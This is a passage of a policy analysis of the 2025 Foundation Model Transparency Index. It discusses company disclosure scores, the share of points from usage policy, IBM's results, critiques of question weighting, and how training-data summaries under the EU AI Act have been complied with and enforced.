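None of these reasons concerns usage policies, which fits the view that companies give up little by publishing them. But two of the five concern measurement rather than secrecy. If Google is right about them, some of the low scores on impact reflect information that companies don't have. The lack of a standard is a weak excuse for not disclosing environmental impact, since IBM and Writer both published the energy and water they used for training.

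Anthropic's blanket answer is harder to assess because it does not explain what harm each disclosure would do. According to Stanford CRFM's report on the company, Anthropic gave this answer even when asked for the purpose of each step in its data processing, for which a short answer such as "removes toxic data" is acceptable. A rival would seem to gain little from that, though the list of steps might reveal more.

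Wan and colleagues offer an explanation that neither company gives, which is the risk of copyright suits. They point out that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A company facing a claim of that size has an obvious reason to say little about its data, and probably also a reason not to admit that copyright risk is why.

Anthropic and Google both earned the point for describing how they protect their model weights from theft. Wan and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can disclose some security information at little or no risk.

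### How much usage policy adds to the totals

The table shows how many of each company's 2025 points came from usage policy. The paper's text does not state the totals for Alibaba and DeepSeek, but they can be calculated from its other figures.

| Company | Total score | Usage policy points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 14 | 3 | 21% |
| Midjourney | 14 | 3 | 21% |
| Mistral | 18 | 3 | 17% |
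| Alibaba | 26 | 3 | 12% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 5 | 11% |
| Amazon | 39 | 4 | 10% |
| Google | 41 | 4 | 10% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 3 | 9% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 9% |
| Meta | 31 | 2 | 6% |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 4 | 6% |
| Writer | 72 | 4 | 6% |
| IBM | 95 | 4 | 4% |

Usage policy accounts for 5% of the questions but 9% of the points awarded, and the lowest-scoring companies relied on it most. The criticism fits companies like xAI well, which got 12 of its 14 points from usage policy, rules for the model's behavior, release information such as terms of use, and safeguards for people who build on the model.

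Whether these disclosures are easy to make matters much less for the ranking. Without the five usage policy questions, the average score would fall only from 41% to 39%, and the companies would stay in the same order, except that DeepSeek and Meta would tie. Every company passed two of the five questions, so those two can't affect the order.

EleutherAI also predicted that large companies would win because they can afford to hire people to write the documents, but the 2025 results do not support this. Writer and AI21 Labs, both startups, scored far above Google, Amazon and Meta. The six established technology firms averaged 41 points and the seven startups averaged 40. (Wan and colleagues give 46 and 36, which do not match the company scores.) Staff time still matters. Seven of the companies that the index team approached declined to take part, and one of them said its staff were too busy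 to write a report.

### What IBM's score shows

IBM earned all 34 upstream points, including those for data and compute. It disclosed, for example, that its model cost about $10 million to build, of which $4 million went on processing data. So a company can answer even the questions that most of its competitors refuse.

This openness may not have been costly for IBM. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers reward it, because a firm that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks. IBM advertises its models as trustworthy by contrasting them with models trained on pirated data. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged about five times as many upstream points as the others. Yet one company declined to take part in the index, saying that such transparency does not suit firms that sell to businesses, and Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39.

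IBM may also have less to lose from disclosure. Its flagship in the index is a small model, and a rival would learn little from a $10 million budget about how to build the largest ones. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about compute for the models thought to use the most.

IBM's example therefore weakens the claim that the market makes disclosure about data impossible, but it does not show that OpenAI or Google could do the same with no more difficulty. IBM missed only one usage policy point, for enforcement statistics, which were harder, at least for IBM, to disclose than a full account of its training data.

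### Stricter questions and useful answers

The 2025 edition addressed part of EleutherAI's criticism by making some questions stricter. EleutherAI had complained that GPT-4 earned half the points for methods and basic model properties in 2023, although OpenAI had disclosed nothing of substance about how it made the model. In 2025, OpenAI scored zero on the four questions about the model itself. The rule that credits developers for naming whoever holds missing information addressed another complaint, that the energy questions penalized developers who rent their computers.

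The stricter approach did not extend to the two questions about permitted users and uses. The team also gave companies sample answers for the first time, which makes it easier to meet a criterion without adding much information, as AI21 Labs did on enforcement.

Disclosures that take little effort can still be useful. A business needs to know which uses a developer forbids before it builds a product on the model. Researchers also need to know the rules, because testing whether a model will write malware may break a ban on malware. For the same reason, the index has a separate question on "safe harbor", which covers whether a developer discloses if it will take legal action against outsiders who test its model in good faith. Wan and colleagues based this question partly on a 2024 paper in which Shayne Longpre and co-authors proposed protecting such testers.

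### Whether weighting would help

The index could give less weight to disclosures that are easy to make. EleutherAI argued that how much each topic counts is largely a by-product of how many questions the team wrote on it. EleutherAI considers a model's weights and training data the most fundamental forms of transparency, but in 2023 releasing them was worth three points out of 100.

Different weights would change some results. For example, DeepSeek would overtake OpenAI if the upstream questions counted double. But someone has to choose the weights, and people want different things from the index. An author who wants to know whether a company trained on her books cares about data sources, while a researcher worried about losing an account cares about enforcement. Shen and colleagues make a similar point about laws on training data: each goal, such as protecting privacy or copyright, requires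 its own kind of disclosure.

Weighting disclosures by the burden they place on developers would be harder still, because that burden differs between companies. A developer with few licensed sources can name them easily, but one in the middle of a lawsuit takes a risk by doing so. Such a weighting would also reward companies for what they give up rather than for what the public learns.

Weighting also wouldn't address EleutherAI's broader objection that a single score encourages companies to game it. EleutherAI would prefer work on specific tools and policies to a scorecard of any kind. The index already publishes scores by subject, so a reader who thinks usage policy points are easy to earn can ignore them. That seems better than new weights, which would build one group's priorities into the total.

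### What the EU's rule on training data has changed

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, roughly the same as foundation models, to publish a summary of the content used to train them. The requirement began on 2 August 2025, and regulators could enforce it from 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the requirement began.

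Developers must use a six-page template from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template covers public and private datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data (material generated by AI models), and how the developer respects copyright and removes illegal content.

In places, the template requires less than the index. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template* that the template requires only limited information on licensed data. The advocacy group Open Future criticizes it in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* for accepting broad ranges instead of exact figures. A developer that met only the template's minimum would probably still miss the index's points for licensed sources and data size.

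Companies were slow to publish the required summaries of training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that in March, OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published one.

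Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab counted 39 in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). A later count in the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* reached 80, with another 46 models apparently lacking a summary. Even Midjourney, which scored zero on the index's upstream questions, has now published one.

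The summaries are mostly poor. The lab graded most large developers' summaries C or C+ for transparency and between C and D+ for usefulness. In August it found that no developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the template calls for them. Some developers used wording such as "may use" a filter, so readers could not tell whether they had used it. A few small developers, such as the French company Pleias, earned top grades, so the template allows good answers.

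Nine of the 13 companies in the 2025 index have at least one summary on the lab's list. The four without one are Alibaba and the index's three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs). The lab considers summaries missing for several of IBM's Granite 4 models and for Writer's Palmyra X6, though it calls this analysis preliminary and says summaries are hard to find. If the lab is right, a company can answer nearly every question for the index without publishing a document the law requires.

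The lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. According to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, officials asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules and contacted those that had not published a summary. Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual turnover.

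So far, the law has made it harder to publish nothing about training data, but giving vague answers is still easy. Better enforcement could change that, although outsiders often cannot check what a company says about its data. Shen and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from a model's answers whether its developer obtained consent to use someone's data. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that these laws also leave out the practices and reasoning behind companies' datasets.
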